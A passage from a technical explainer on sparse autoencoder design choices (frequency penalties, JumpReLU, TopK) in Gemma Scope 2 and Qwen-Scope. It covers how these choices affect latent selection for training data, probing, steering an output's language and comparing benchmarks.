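The win rate comes from a language model that judged answers to 300 prompts, so the SAE method's lead on Llama amounts to only one or two answers. On Qwen, the SAE method was behind both existing methods. The four highest-scoring latents were the same for both datasets, which suggests that the score reflects general properties of instruction data more than what distinguishes each dataset.

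The SAE's training method may have influenced which latents scored highest. A latent that is active on most tokens can have a high average activation, but Gemma Scope 2's frequency penalty discourages such latents. An SAE trained without the penalty might have a different top four latents, which would lead to a different selection of examples. Swift and Psounis's main experiments used a single SAE, so they don't show whether the penalty affected the selection.

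Gemma Scope 2 could not isolate the effect of JumpReLU either, because Google DeepMind combined it with a version of the Matryoshka loss and the penalties described earlier. The release post recommends a medium L0 for finding latents related to a behaviour. For probes, Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that the highest L0 range, 90 to 150, is a better starting point.

*Qwen-Scope* describes several uses of its TopK SAEs. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The Qwen Team found a highly active latent for Chinese text, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. In another, activating a latent for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. Both are single examples, with no comparison to other values of $k$ or other SAE designs, so they show only that a TopK latent can be used to change the language or style of a model's output.

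The Qwen Team also uses latents to compare benchmarks. It collects the latents active on the last token of each question and treats two benchmarks as similar if they activate many of the same latents. TopK affects this measurement because it activates the same number of latents on every token. BatchTopK or JumpReLU, which let that number vary, might make differences in complexity between questions easier to see, but would also make the comparison more sensitive to activation vectors with very large norms.
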